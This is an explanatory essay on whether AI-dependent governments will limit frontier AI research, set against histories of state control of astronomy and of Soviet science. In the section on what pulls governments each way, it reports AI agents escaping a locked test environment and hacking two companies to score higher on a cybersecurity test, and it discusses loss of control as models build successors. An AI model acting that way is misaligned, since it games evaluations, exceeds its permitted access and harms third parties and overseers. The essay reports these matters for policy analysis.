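# Will governments that depend on AI limit the research that produces it?

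## What it means for a government to depend on AI and to limit AI research

In June 2026 the United States government, which opposed new rules for artificial intelligence (AI), barred all foreign nationals, inside the country and abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable AI models in the world. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for all its customers.

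The order controlled a product but not the research behind it, so it did not stop Anthropic from training a stronger successor. Governments buy AI for their offices and armed forces and count on it for economic growth, while some of their own officials and suppliers warn that further research could produce systems that nobody can control. Whether these governments will limit that research is an old kind of problem, since states have also needed knowledge they feared in astronomy, genetics and nuclear physics.

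### How companies build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, translate a letter and work through a maths problem, while other programs are built for one job, such as recognising faces. A model is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts little by little during training until the model does better on examples or scored tasks.

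Training takes computing power, data and people who know how to combine them. The computing power comes from specialised chips in data centres. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) estimate that today's largest models took more than ten billion times as much computing as the largest of 2010. The biggest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Models have improved steadily as the number of operations has risen, so it is an obvious measure for regulators to use. The data are either examples for the model to imitate or tasks with checkable results, which it practises by trial and error (called reinforcement learning).

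Researchers propose a change, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and include whatever works in the next large training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the whole process, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

AI systems now do part of the work of designing, coding and testing better AI systems, which is called automated AI research. The research group Epoch AI devised a scale for it that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It had not reached AL5 for any of that work.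 At OpenAI in the same month, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of the human research staff, though people still chose the priorities. Speeding up some steps does not speed up the whole research process in proportion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it.

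Very few organisations can pay for all this. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from companies of this kind. It also reports that the leading developers together probably still used less than half of the world total, so a good deal of computing power lies outside their laboratories. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. A defence ministry that wants frontier AI therefore mostly has to buy it from firms whose research it neither funds nor directs.

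A government could step in at several points along this chain. It could ration chips, cap the size of a training run, restrict what AI agents may do inside a laboratory, or forbid staff to publish a method. It could also leave all of that alone and control who buys the finished model. The choice matters because the same chips train new models and run old ones. A ban on new AI data centres would slow research, but it would also leave less capacity for using AI on other problems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, raised this objection to a recent proposal of that sort.

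### What a state loses if AI stops, or stops improving

A state's dependence on existing AI is the loss it would suffer if today's models disappeared, while its dependence on further research is the loss it would suffer if those models never improved. These losses can be very different in size.

A hypothetical pensions ministry saves $400 million a year by using AI models to read its post, check claims and catch errors. It expects better models to increase the annual saving by $40 million each year, to $440 million next year and $480 million the year after. If someone switches the models off, the ministry loses the whole $440 million next year. If research stops but the models keep running, it still saves $400 million and forgoes $40 million. In that first year, it depends eleven times as much on the existing models as on further research.

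The gap narrows with time. After *n* years without better models, the ministry forgoes $40 million × *n* a year, so in the tenth year it forgoes $400 million, as much as it saves now. Over the first five years, a freeze costs it $600 million, against $2.6 billion for a switch-off. If research pauses for only one year and then resumes at its old speed, the ministry stays one step behind and forgoes $40 million in every later year. A minister with one budget to balance would barely notice a slowdown, but a treasury planning for thirty years would notice it.

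A government loses even less from a freeze if it has been slow to adopt AI. If the ministry has put the current models into only half its offices, its savings will keep rising as it equips the rest, whether or not anyone trains a better model. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well the armed forces absorb it, and compared it to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if model capabilities stayed at their mid-2026 level.

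A rival can make a freeze much more expensive. Suppose a hostile state whose models are a year behind continues its research during the freeze, catches up, and uses its new models to break into the pension system, costing the ministry $300 million a year. The freeze then costs the ministry $340 million that year instead of $40 million. The race argument, which claims that a state cannot limit its own research because a rival would overtake it, starts from this possibility. Critics made a version of this argument even about the June shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks and forbade no training. They argued that the shutdown had given Chinese developers time to close the gap, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

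### Four kinds of limit

People who argue about "regulating AI" often mean different things by it.

A limit on research is a rule or funding decision that stops or slows the creation of new knowledge or systems. A law against training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations would be one. Companies can also limit their own research. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in July 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems.

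A government would limit the publication of AI research if it classified the recipe for training a strong model, or required a laboratory to get approval before publishing it. The laboratory could continue its work, but outsiders could not learn the recipe or build on it. Commercial secrecy already has much the same effect. According to IFP, OpenAI published detailed information on the architecture, training recipe and data of its model GPT-3 in 2020, but frontier companies are no longer that open.

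A limit on access governs who may obtain a finished product, as the June order did. Before that order, US export controls had for years covered the chips and tools behind AI but not the models, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. When a country restricts chip exports, it limits access to a product, but it also slows research in countries that cannot buy the chips. IFP wants the United States to tighten its chip controls partly because a longer lead would give it more time to manage the risks of automated AI research.

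A limit on use, such as a law forbidding the police to run face recognition on a crowd, governs what people may do with a product they already have. Suppliers also write such limits into contracts, and Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

When AI is used to automate AI research, limiting access to a model can also limit research. The June order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a researcher there without the best model works more slowly.

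A government may adopt one of these limits and reject the rest. Ten days before the June order, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models before release, as AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported. In the same month, a draft bill in Congress proposed a three-year override of all US state laws on the "development" of AI models, while letting the states legislate on "deployment". Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called this the most controversial part of the bill. Under it, a state such as California could have limited the use of AI but not the research.

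Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities, especially by limiting automated AI research, without halting the use of existing models. The term spread in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The blogger thezvi reprinted their letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that the signatories wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing down but were not yet asking for a slowdown.

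IFP finds the word vague and proposes defining it as an if-then rule. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it reasons to move chips and staff to running existing models for customers, building new applications, or making further automation safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster under this scheme than they do today.

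OpenAI's records give some idea of where the chips would go. On 7 August the company confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The freed capacity went to other training and experiments, so a government that wanted pacing to benefit users would have to make sure the freed chips reached them.

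### What pulls governments each way

Military rivalry is the most familiar reason to refuse a limit on research. Weapons stay in service for decades, and faster research could make them obsolete before they are due to retire. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this danger with submarines, which deter an attacker because they are hard to find. If AI sped up the science of detecting them tenfold from 2030, that science would make a century's worth of progress before 2040. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve next missile submarines first went to sea, detection would have reached a level otherwise expected fifty years after the end of the fleet's planned life. No navy would want a rival to be the only one with that ability.

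Growth matters to every ministry. Pruet and colleagues cite economic modelling by Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles within three years if AI that can match people across most intellectual work needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. Even with that condition, a finance minister can hardly ignore the forecast. Growth also brings tax revenue from AI companies' profits, their employees' wages and their shareholders' gains. By June 2026, investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion.

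Some people also hope that AI will solve the problems it causes. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for automating research, since an automated researcher could work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic tried this on a small scale by giving a team of Claude agents an open question in safety research, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. If AI can help solve the problems it causes, a blunt limit on AI research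 would also hold back safety work.

A government might limit AI research because of accidents, misuse or loss of control. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People could also misuse AI deliberately. AI models can already design working viral genomes, and IFP points out that where attackers can exploit a new ability before defenders can counter it, faster research leaves defenders less time. Loss of control would be worse than accidents or misuse. Anthropic fears that the rare faults of today's models could compound as models build their own successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people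 could no longer correct them.

A government has reason to fear an AI supplier whose internal models are far ahead of the ones it sells, because the company could then have an advantage in hacking or persuasion that the government lacks. The government could respond by limiting research, but it could also take control of the company. Voters are harder to predict. They want jobs and cheaper services, but IFP expects them to demand action if serious harm occurs, and worries that politicians would then adopt crude policies.

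### Four rival answers

Some observers expect that governments will not limit AI research at all. They rely on the race argument, and Axios likened the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by pressing on, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. If parties agreed to slow down together, each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping the agreement, and Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. Trump's response to a call for a slowdown in September 2026 gives this view some support. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the call, Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

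Others think governments will limit AI research only after a disaster, because officials discount a danger until it has hurt someone and then move quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has long advocated rapid development, said after the July break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". People who hold this view disagree about how bad the disaster would have to be and whether an unprepared government could respond sensibly.

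A third group holds that governments already limit access but not research, and does not find this odd. A state that restricts sales of a model can still use the model itself, and its laboratories can keep working on the next one. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, in the same month as the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released a new model first to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request. Members of this group disagree about whether control of access will remain a stable arrangement or be a first step towards control of training.

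The remaining answer is that governments can limit research, because slowing it does users little harm. The pension ministry would keep its $400 million a year, and chips freed from the riskiest experiments could serve more offices like it. Defenders of this answer have to show that rivals would slow down too, or that the leading state has a large enough lead to give some of it up. They also have to say how long the slowdown would last, because the ministry's yearly loss grows as the slowdown continues.

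## Astronomy under Roman emperors, Chinese dynasties and the papacy

Roman emperors, Chinese dynasties and the popes all relied on people who could calculate where the sun, moon and planets would stand on a given day, and all three punished some of those people. Rome lost little from the limits it imposed, but the Chinese court eventually had nobody who could tell whether its calendar was right.

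### Rome kept its astrologers and expelled them

Romans did not clearly separate astronomy from astrology. To cast a horoscope, an astrologer had to work out where the stars and planets had been at the moment of birth. By the middle of the first century AD, *mathematicus*, the Latin word for a mathematician, usually meant an astrologer, according to Janssen's *Religio illicita?* (2020), a study of Roman law and religion.

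Roman emperors wanted the results of astrology. Tiberius, who ruled from AD 14 to 37, kept the astrologer Thrasyllus at his side and used divination every day, according to an ancient account collected in Harland's *Babylonian and Persian wisdom* (2024). His predecessor Augustus published his own horoscope and put Capricorn, his adopted sign, on his coins. People in the Greek-speaking world associated personal horoscopes with kings, so Wray, in *Astrology in Ancient Rome*, interprets this as an unspoken bid for royal power.

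Anyone who could cast the emperor's horoscope could also name a date for his death, and even an unsound forecast could cause trouble. According to Tacitus, an astrologer called Ptolemy told Otho, a nobleman who had been close to Nero, that he would outlive the emperor. When Nero died first, Ptolemy's reputation rose, and he used it to persuade Otho that he would become emperor and ought to rebel. In January 69 Otho's soldiers murdered the emperor Galba and put Otho in his place.

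In AD 11 Augustus, by then in his seventies, forbade seers to prophesy to anyone in private, or to prophesy about death even when others were present. Wray thinks Augustus feared that an unwelcome forecast would stir up the citizens or the army and disrupt the handover to Tiberius. The ban restricted how seers used their knowledge, but within those limits they could still study the sky and teach others.

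The only evidence for the edict comes from Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 56.25*, who wrote about two centuries later. Janssen suspects that Dio attributed the law of his own day to the reign of Augustus. No record of a trial under the edict survives. The law of Dio's day is better documented. The jurist Ulpian, writing around AD 200, explained that people who asked about the emperor's health faced death or another severe punishment, while those who asked about their own health or a relative's were punished less severely. He added that the early authorities had punished people for practicing astrology but not for knowing it, though this view later changed.

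Rome also tried to get rid of astrologers. A magistrate ordered them out of Italy in 139 BC, and Augustus's lieutenant Agrippa drove them from the city in 33 BC. The next expulsion followed the trial in AD 16 of Libo Drusus, a young aristocrat related to the imperial family. According to Tacitus, a false friend had encouraged Libo to consult astrologers, magicians and interpreters of dreams, and the prosecution produced a paper with sinister marks beside the names of the emperor and several senators. Libo killed himself before the verdict. The senate then expelled astrologers and magicians from Italy, and the authorities executed two of them. Janssen points out that every other ancient source on the trial mentions only a plot against Tiberius, not divination, so the astrologers may have been punished for a conspiracy in which they had little part. Tiberius pardoned those who promised to give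 up their art, and kept his own astrologer, Thrasyllus.

The senate expelled astrologers again in 52, after a nobleman had asked them when the emperor Claudius would die. Tacitus called the decree "drastic and impotent". When the emperor Vitellius gave astrologers until 1 October 69 to leave Italy, someone put up a placard ordering him to be dead by the same day.

Astrologers could keep practicing in exile. In AD 66 an informer noticed that messengers kept arriving to consult Pammenes, an exiled astrologer, and that a rich Roman was paying him a yearly pension. Harland, drawing on the historian Pauline Ripat, finds very little evidence that the mass expulsions worked or were even practicable. The poet Manilius was writing a five-book poem about astrology around the time of the edict of AD 11, and in the third book he came close to revealing how to calculate the length of a person's life.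 Wray writes that astrology enjoyed a golden age under Tiberius.

Tacitus wrote in his *Histories* (1.22) that Rome would always ban astrologers and always keep them. Janssen infers from the future tense that there was no permanent law and that each ruler had to issue the ban again. Emperors wanted forecasts for themselves but not for their rivals, so a ban that lapsed every few years probably suited them.

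### China made the calendar a state monopoly

Every Chinese dynasty issued a yearly calendar, which fixed the months and marked the lucky days for ceremonies. A correct calendar supported the emperor's claim to rule with Heaven's approval, and a solar eclipse that his astronomers had failed to forecast was a bad omen. The emperor's Astronomical Bureau handled both *li*, the mathematics of regular events such as new moons and eclipses, and *tianwen*, the reading of omens in the sky. Dynasties feared private omen reading much as Roman emperors feared private horoscopes, because a rebel could point to a comet as proof that Heaven had abandoned the throne.

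For centuries the mathematical side was open to outsiders. *Doors Open and Shut* (2016), a conference presentation on the Bureau's history, counts 117 people whom the official histories name in connection with *li* between 206 BC and AD 420. Only 31% of them held posts in the Bureau, 5% were emperors, and the other 64% came from elsewhere. Someone with a better method could petition the throne, and the court would test the method or hold a public debate on it. The histories name 36 people for the Tang dynasty (618–907), or about 12 a century, compared with 19 a century in the earlier period. These counts depend on whom the official historians chose to mention, but they suggest the field was narrowing long before any general ban on private calendar work.

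By the Tang, the state restricted omen reading and discouraged people from learning *tianwen* by themselves. A few families had come to dominate the Bureau, including the Gautamas, who were of Indian descent. When the An Lushan rebellion (755–763) scattered these families, the state had few people to replace them. In an edict of 2 March 767, the emperor admitted that most of the staff were missing and asked officials throughout the country to send in the name of anyone, officer or commoner, who understood *tianwen*.

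Restrictions could lower the standard of recruits as well as their number. In 1275, under the Mongol Yuan dynasty, the Bureau had to rewrite its entrance examination for commoners because the state had barred outsiders from using texts that the old one covered. The new examination was easier, so the Bureau limited the number of candidates and gave those who passed further training. But Yuan posts were not hereditary, and within a few years a team of astronomers and scholars produced arguably the most precise calendar system in the Chinese tradition. The Ming dynasty, which drove out the Mongols in 1368, kept that system with few changes.

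The Ming founder then restricted research itself. According to Shen Defu, a late Ming writer, the new state outlawed the study of *tianwen*, sent people who practised *li* to the frontier and executed anyone who created a new system of *li*. A law of 1373 barred the Bureau's staff from ever moving to other work. Their sons and grandsons had to study astronomy and mathematics and nothing else, and those who refused faced banishment to the far south.

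The calendar failed gradually. A calendar system starts from a fixed date and adds up average lengths for the month and the year, so a tiny mistake in an average grows with every cycle. If the system makes the month one second too long, its new moons come 52 minutes late after 250 years, or about 3,092 lunar months. Nobody would notice the error in the first decade, but after 250 years an eclipse forecast would be visibly wrong. Earlier dynasties had replaced their systems from time to time to correct such errors. When the Jesuit Johann Adam Schall von Bell updated the imperial calendar in the 1640s, it had gone without a major revision for more than 250 years, according to *Astronomy Domine* (Jenne, 2018).

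It is hard to say how much of this the ban caused, partly because officials enforced it inconsistently. In 1597 they jailed the scholar Xing Yunlu for practising astronomy privately. Three years later Matteo Ricci, the Italian Jesuit who founded the mission in Beijing, wrote that the law still made unauthorised study of mathematics punishable by death but that nobody obeyed it any longer. A law that officials rarely enforce may still deter cautious people, and it gives reformers no safe way to bring a better method to court.

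*Doors Open and Shut* puts much of the blame on the clans inside the Bureau. Families took over the directorship before the bans appeared, and they ran the office longer and more directly than the throne did. A family that trains its own successors does not need outside talent and has some reason to fear it. The Bureau also learned little from the foreigners it employed. Its Muslim astronomers had owned a Persian copy of Euclid's *Elements*, the founding text of Greek geometry, since the thirteenth century, but they worked in a separate office and had little influence on Chinese-language astronomy. Ricci's team did not finish its translation of Euclid until 1607, and bans on private study do not explain that gap of three centuries.

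The argument is strong for the Tang but weaker for the Ming, because the law of 1373 made the customary practice of family succession compulsory. From then on the government enforced both the ban on astronomy outside the Bureau and hereditary recruitment within it, and their effects are difficult to separate. Together they left the state with no critics who could safely point out its mistakes.

The court eventually bypassed its own rules. In June 1629 the Bureau predicted the wrong time for a solar eclipse. Xu Guangqi, a high official and Christian convert who had translated Euclid with Ricci, came closer using European methods. The emperor let Xu set up a separate Calendar Reform Bureau, which hired Jesuits, including Schall, and compiled a large handbook of the new astronomy. The dynasty fell in 1644 before it had used the handbook.

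### The Calendar Case of 1664–1669

The Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, put Schall in charge of the Astronomical Bureau as soon as they took Beijing. The appointment made him enemies. Jami (2015) recounts in *Revisiting the Calendar Case (1664-1669)* that Schall had the Bureau's Muslim Section closed in 1657 after bitter conflicts with its head, Wu Mingxuan. Even a fellow Jesuit had denounced him to Rome as superstitious for choosing lucky days for state rituals.

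Schall was nearly executed over the choice of a lucky day. In 1658 an infant prince died and was mistakenly buried at an unlucky hour. The prince's mother and then the emperor died soon afterwards, both of smallpox. Yang Guangxian, a scholar with no official post, blamed these deaths on the Bureau and therefore on Schall, and in 1664 he also accused the Jesuits of sedition. The new emperor, Kangxi, was a child, and the four regents who ruled for him took up the charges. In April 1665 the judges proposed executing Schall and seven other Bureau officials by dismemberment. The regents pardoned Schall because of his past service but had five Christian astronomers beheaded.

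Yang approved of the methods Muslim astronomers had brought to China, and was willing to accept Western astronomy if China did not have to admit Jesuits and their religion with it. The regents gave Schall's post to Yang, who did not want it, and put Wu in charge of the calendar.

The loss soon affected the calendar. In 1668 Wu reported several mistakes in the one he had just issued for the following year. Kangxi, now in his teens, turned to Schall's former assistant Ferdinand Verbiest, who had continued to practise astronomy under house arrest. Verbiest found more mistakes. Neither the emperor nor his officials understood astronomy, so he needed a test they could all follow to decide between the two men. Verbiest proposed predicting the length of the shadow that an upright pole would cast on three successive days. An astronomer can calculate the length in advance from the height of the sun,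 and an official can check it with a measuring rod. At midwinter, when the noon sun is about 27 degrees above the horizon in Beijing, the shadow is about twice as long as the pole is tall.

Verbiest passed this test and others, and in 1669 he took over Wu's post. The emperor also ordered a special committee to justify its decision to overturn the verdict against Schall. The historian Chu Pingyi argues that Verbiest won by getting the emperor to accept tests that Verbiest himself had designed. Jami replies that the emperor had asked for visible proof because the judges were laymen, so disputes between fellow experts are a poor model for what happened. Politics also played a part. Two months after the appointment, Kangxi arrested Oboi, the regent who had come to dominate the government, and Verbiest then accused Yang of having been Oboi's favourite.

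The reversal made the calendar accurate again, but it did not give the state trustworthy astronomers of its own. Missionaries held Verbiest's position for more than a century, and according to Jenne, Jesuit astronomers served the court until 1805. Kangxi later recalled feeling "sick at heart" that nobody at court understood the calendar, and wrote that he had studied astronomy for more than twenty years so that no one could confuse him about it.

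### The Church kept Copernicus as a hypothesis

The Catholic Church needed astronomy to date Easter, which falls on the first Sunday after the first full moon of spring. Its calendar, inherited from Julius Caesar, made the year about 11 minutes too long, which added up to a day every 128 years. Between the Council of Nicaea in 325, whose calendar the Church took as its standard, and 1582, the first day of spring slipped by about ten days. Pope Gregory XIII therefore dropped ten days from October 1582 and shortened the average year. According to *What does the Decree on Copernicanism Say?*, a historical commentary, the astronomy of Nicolaus Copernicus played a role in this reform.

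Copernicus argued in 1543 that the earth turns on its axis and travels round the sun, and for seventy years almost nobody in Rome objected. After 1610, Galileo's discoveries with the telescope made the idea a matter of public argument. In 1615 Paolo Antonio Foscarini, a Carmelite friar, published a letter claiming that it agreed with the Bible. The Church feared for its authority to interpret Scripture, which speaks of a moving sun.

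In February 1616 a panel of theologians took five days to judge the idea of a motionless sun formally heretical. Pope Paul V never made that judgment public, but Cardinal Bellarmine privately ordered Galileo to abandon the idea. On 5 March the Congregation of the Index, the office that censored books, issued a decree. The *1616 Decree of the Holy Congregation for the Index against Copernicanism* banned Foscarini's letter and every other book that taught the same idea, while Copernicus's *On the Revolutions* was only "suspended until corrected". The cardinals placed this passage after a list of five Protestant works, four of which the Church had already condemned the year before. The commentary suggests that they wanted to draw less attention to it because they doubted that their doctrinal position was sound.

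The corrections to Copernicus's book came out in 1620, and the Vatican Observatory has reprinted them in full. The censors explained that they allowed the book because it contained many things that were "very useful generally". They objected where Copernicus presented the earth's motion as a fact. They renamed one chapter "On the Hypothesis of the Triple Motion of the Earth, and Its Demonstration". Where Copernicus had written that an apparent movement in the sky "is correctly attributed to the motion of the Earth", they replaced "correctly" with "consequently", so that the sentence stated only what followed from an assumption. They could have cut the whole chapter in which Copernicus answered the ancient arguments for a stationary earth, but they amended it to satisfy scholars.

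The Church's objection to a moving earth did not affect the arithmetic of astronomy. To forecast where Mars will appear, an astronomer needs only its position relative to the earth. If the earth is at 1 on a line and Mars is at 2.5, the difference is 1.5. If everything is moved back by 1 so that the earth stays fixed at 0, Mars is at 1.5 and the difference is the same. Because the tables work equally well whether or not the reader believes that the earth moves, the Church could use the theory while forbidding the claim that it was true. Soviet ideologues later tried something similar with physics.

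Whether the ban also limited research depends on what astronomers wanted to find out. It did not hinder someone computing the date of a full moon, but Galileo wanted to know how the world was built, and he could no longer answer that question in print. He saw that the ban was not a formal ruling on doctrine and might be reversed, so after Urban VIII became pope he tried again with his *Dialogue Concerning Two Chief World Systems* (1632). The book set out the arguments as a conversation, but the Inquisition concluded that Galileo was defending the idea that the earth moves. In 1633 it made him renounce the idea and confined him to house arrest for the rest of his life.

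The trial limited the permission that the corrections of 1620 had seemed to give. Authors could use a moving earth in calculations, but they could not present evidence that it moved, even if they called it a hypothesis. The trial also had an effect outside the Inquisition's territory. René Descartes, who was living in the Protestant Dutch Republic, held back a nearly finished treatise on physics when he heard of the sentence. The Church did not lift its general ban on Copernican books until 1757, and according to the commentary, it kept the individually condemned works on the Index until 1822.

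### What the rulers protected

All three authorities protected the uses of astronomy that they needed, and punished people who worked outside their control or claimed to know something that only the ruler could declare. Tiberius could have a horoscope cast every day, while Libo's interest in astrologers helped to ruin him. The cardinals treated Copernicus, who was dead and whose work was useful, far more gently than Foscarini, who was telling people how to read the Bible.

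Only the Ming founder tried to stop people outside the state from producing new astronomy, and his dynasty's own knowledge suffered the clearest damage. This is a single case, and the Bureau's family clans caused some of the harm. Errors in the calendar the Ming had inherited grew slowly, which helps explain why the ban lasted so long. The calendar stayed good enough for generations, so no emperor had a pressing reason to let outsiders improve it until its forecasts failed in public.

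## Genetics, physics and computing under Stalin

The Ming court lived with a slowly failing calendar for generations, but after the Second World War Stalin's government wanted an atomic bomb, guided missiles and bigger harvests within a few years. It also distrusted the Western science that could provide them. Between 1948 and 1953 party officials, and scientists who hoped for their favour, attacked genetics, physics and computing on similar ideological grounds. Genetics was suppressed, physics avoided the most serious damage, and computing continued with a censored vocabulary. The same rulers were in power throughout, so the cases come fairly close to an experiment on whether military need protects a science.

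Stalin told scientists in February 1946 to overtake the science of other countries, while the party's ideologists told them to criticise and destroy it. Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, explains that scientists had to borrow Western work in order to surpass it, but borrowing invited the charge of "kowtowing" to the West. Another common charge was idealism, which meant making reality depend on the mind. The official Marxist philosophy held that matter exists whether or not anyone observes it.

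### Lysenko's victory in August 1948

Trofim Lysenko was an agricultural scientist who rejected genetics. Geneticists hold that a wheat plant passes on its genes and that hardship during its life does not adapt them to that hardship, so breeders get hardier wheat by crossing and selecting plants over many seasons. Lysenko taught that plants inherit characteristics their parents acquired. If he had been right, farmers could have made a crop hardier simply by treating it. He promised huge increases in yields, which never came, according to *We can always shoot them later* (Baxter 2009), a review of Ethan Pollock's archival history of Stalin's science campaigns. By the late 1930s Lysenko dominated agricultural research, and in 1943 his most eminent opponent, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison.

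In early 1948 the geneticists seemed to be recovering. The Academy of Sciences, which ran most fundamental research, approved a second genetics institute outside Lysenko's control, and in April the party's supervisor of science, Yuri Zhdanov, spoke against him. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, recounts how Lysenko then complained directly to Stalin and won his support. Lysenko prepared a session of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences, a separate body that he headed, so quietly that most of his critics did not attend.

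Stalin edited Lysenko's address himself. Beside a claim that all science reflects class interests, he wrote "Ha ha! And what about mathematics? And Darwinism?" He changed "bourgeois" theories to "idealistic" or "reactionary" ones and "Soviet" biology to "scientific" biology, so that Lysenko would appear to be right about nature as well as loyal. Some geneticists still defended their field, unsure whether the party had taken sides. Near the end of the meeting, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined his report and approved it. The audience rose to applaud, and his opponents recanted one after another.

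The session followed the rules of a party congress, which forbade further debate once the delegates had voted. Later that month the Academy of Sciences replaced its secretary for biology, gave up the second genetics institute and closed the cytogenetics laboratory of Nikolai Dubinin, a leading geneticist. These limits on research lasted until the mid-1960s.

The Soviet Union needed better crops at least as urgently as it needed a bomb, since famine had struck in 1946 and 1947. This did not help the geneticists, because the leadership believed Lysenko would provide those crops. His critics also had no quick way to prove him wrong. A reported harvest depends on weather, soil, seed and the honesty of whoever reports it, so a promoter can explain away several bad years.

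### The physics conference that never met

Physics was a better target for the ideologists. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, two founders of quantum mechanics, taught that nobody can know both the exact position and the exact momentum of a particle, and some of their followers described the particle only in terms of what an observer could measure. Critics called that idealism and quoted a book in which Lenin had attacked "physical" idealists four decades earlier. Critics made the same complaint about Albert Einstein's theory of relativity, in which measurements of time and length depend on the observer's motion.

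Physicists were also quarreling over jobs. Those at Moscow University resented the Academy's control of journals, money and privileges, and Lysenko's success gave them a chance to challenge it. In November 1948 the minister of higher education and Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president and brother of the late geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, drafted a request to the Central Committee for a conference on the failings of physics teaching and research. Kojevnikov thinks Vavilov took part so that the Academy would have a say, since Lysenko had won by fixing the result before the Academy could react.

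The organising committee for a physics conference met 41 times in three months. It booked a 600-seat hall for 21–26 March 1949, printed invitations and approved most of the speeches in advance. In its draft resolution, it accused the theorist Lev Landau and others of grovelling to the West, and asked for more money and graduate students for the universities. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory. According to Baxter's summary of Pollock, however, university physicists wanted to purge idealist tendencies from the subject, and many committee members expected the defenders of quantum mechanics and relativity to be routed.

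The conference did not take place in March as planned. The best-known explanation comes from Igor Golovin, deputy to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project. In Golovin's account, Lavrenti Beria, the former secret police chief who supervised the project, suggested to Kurchatov that physics should drop quantum mechanics and relativity. Kurchatov replied that the bomb's design depended on both, and that the country needed the bomb. Beria told Stalin, who called off the conference and allegedly said, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later."

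Kurchatov would have been right about the physics. When a kilogram of plutonium fissions, the products weigh about 0.9 grams less than the plutonium did. Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*² gives the energy released: 0.0009 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² is about 8 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the energy of 19,000 tons of TNT. Physicists use quantum mechanics to understand how a neutron enters a nucleus and splits it.

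It is much less certain that he said it, because the story rests on memory. The physicist Ludwik Kowalski translated one version into English for an internet mailing list, from another physicist's recollection of what Golovin had told him. David Holloway accepted the story in his history of the Soviet bomb, and reviews such as The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995) repeated it.

Kojevnikov searched the party archives and found no sign that Beria or Stalin took part in the decision to cancel the conference. He adds that no one could safely argue, even in private, that true philosophy might harm true physics, and that Kurchatov had little standing before his first successful test, on 29 August 1949. On 2 April the minister proposed holding the conference on 10 May, this time without Vavilov's signature. A week later the head of the party's propaganda department advised the Central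 Committee's secretaries to postpone it because it was badly prepared, and suggested no new date. They agreed, apparently without much thought, and in October an official filed the papers with a note that the secretaries had cancelled the meeting.

Vavilov was apparently in the room on 9 April to propose making Aleksandr Topchiev, the chairman of the organising committee, a full member of the Academy. Some historians suspect a trade. Others suggest that officials feared for security, or that the Academy physicists had begun to win the argument in committee. Pollock found no explicit reason in the records he studied, and Pechenkin (2025), in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union*, writes that no document settles the matter.

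The decisions Kojevnikov cites date from April, after the conference had missed its opening day, so they explain why it never met but not why it did not meet in March. A telephone call from Beria could have stopped the conference without leaving a written record, so Golovin's story remains possible, though the gap in the documents doesn't make it likely.

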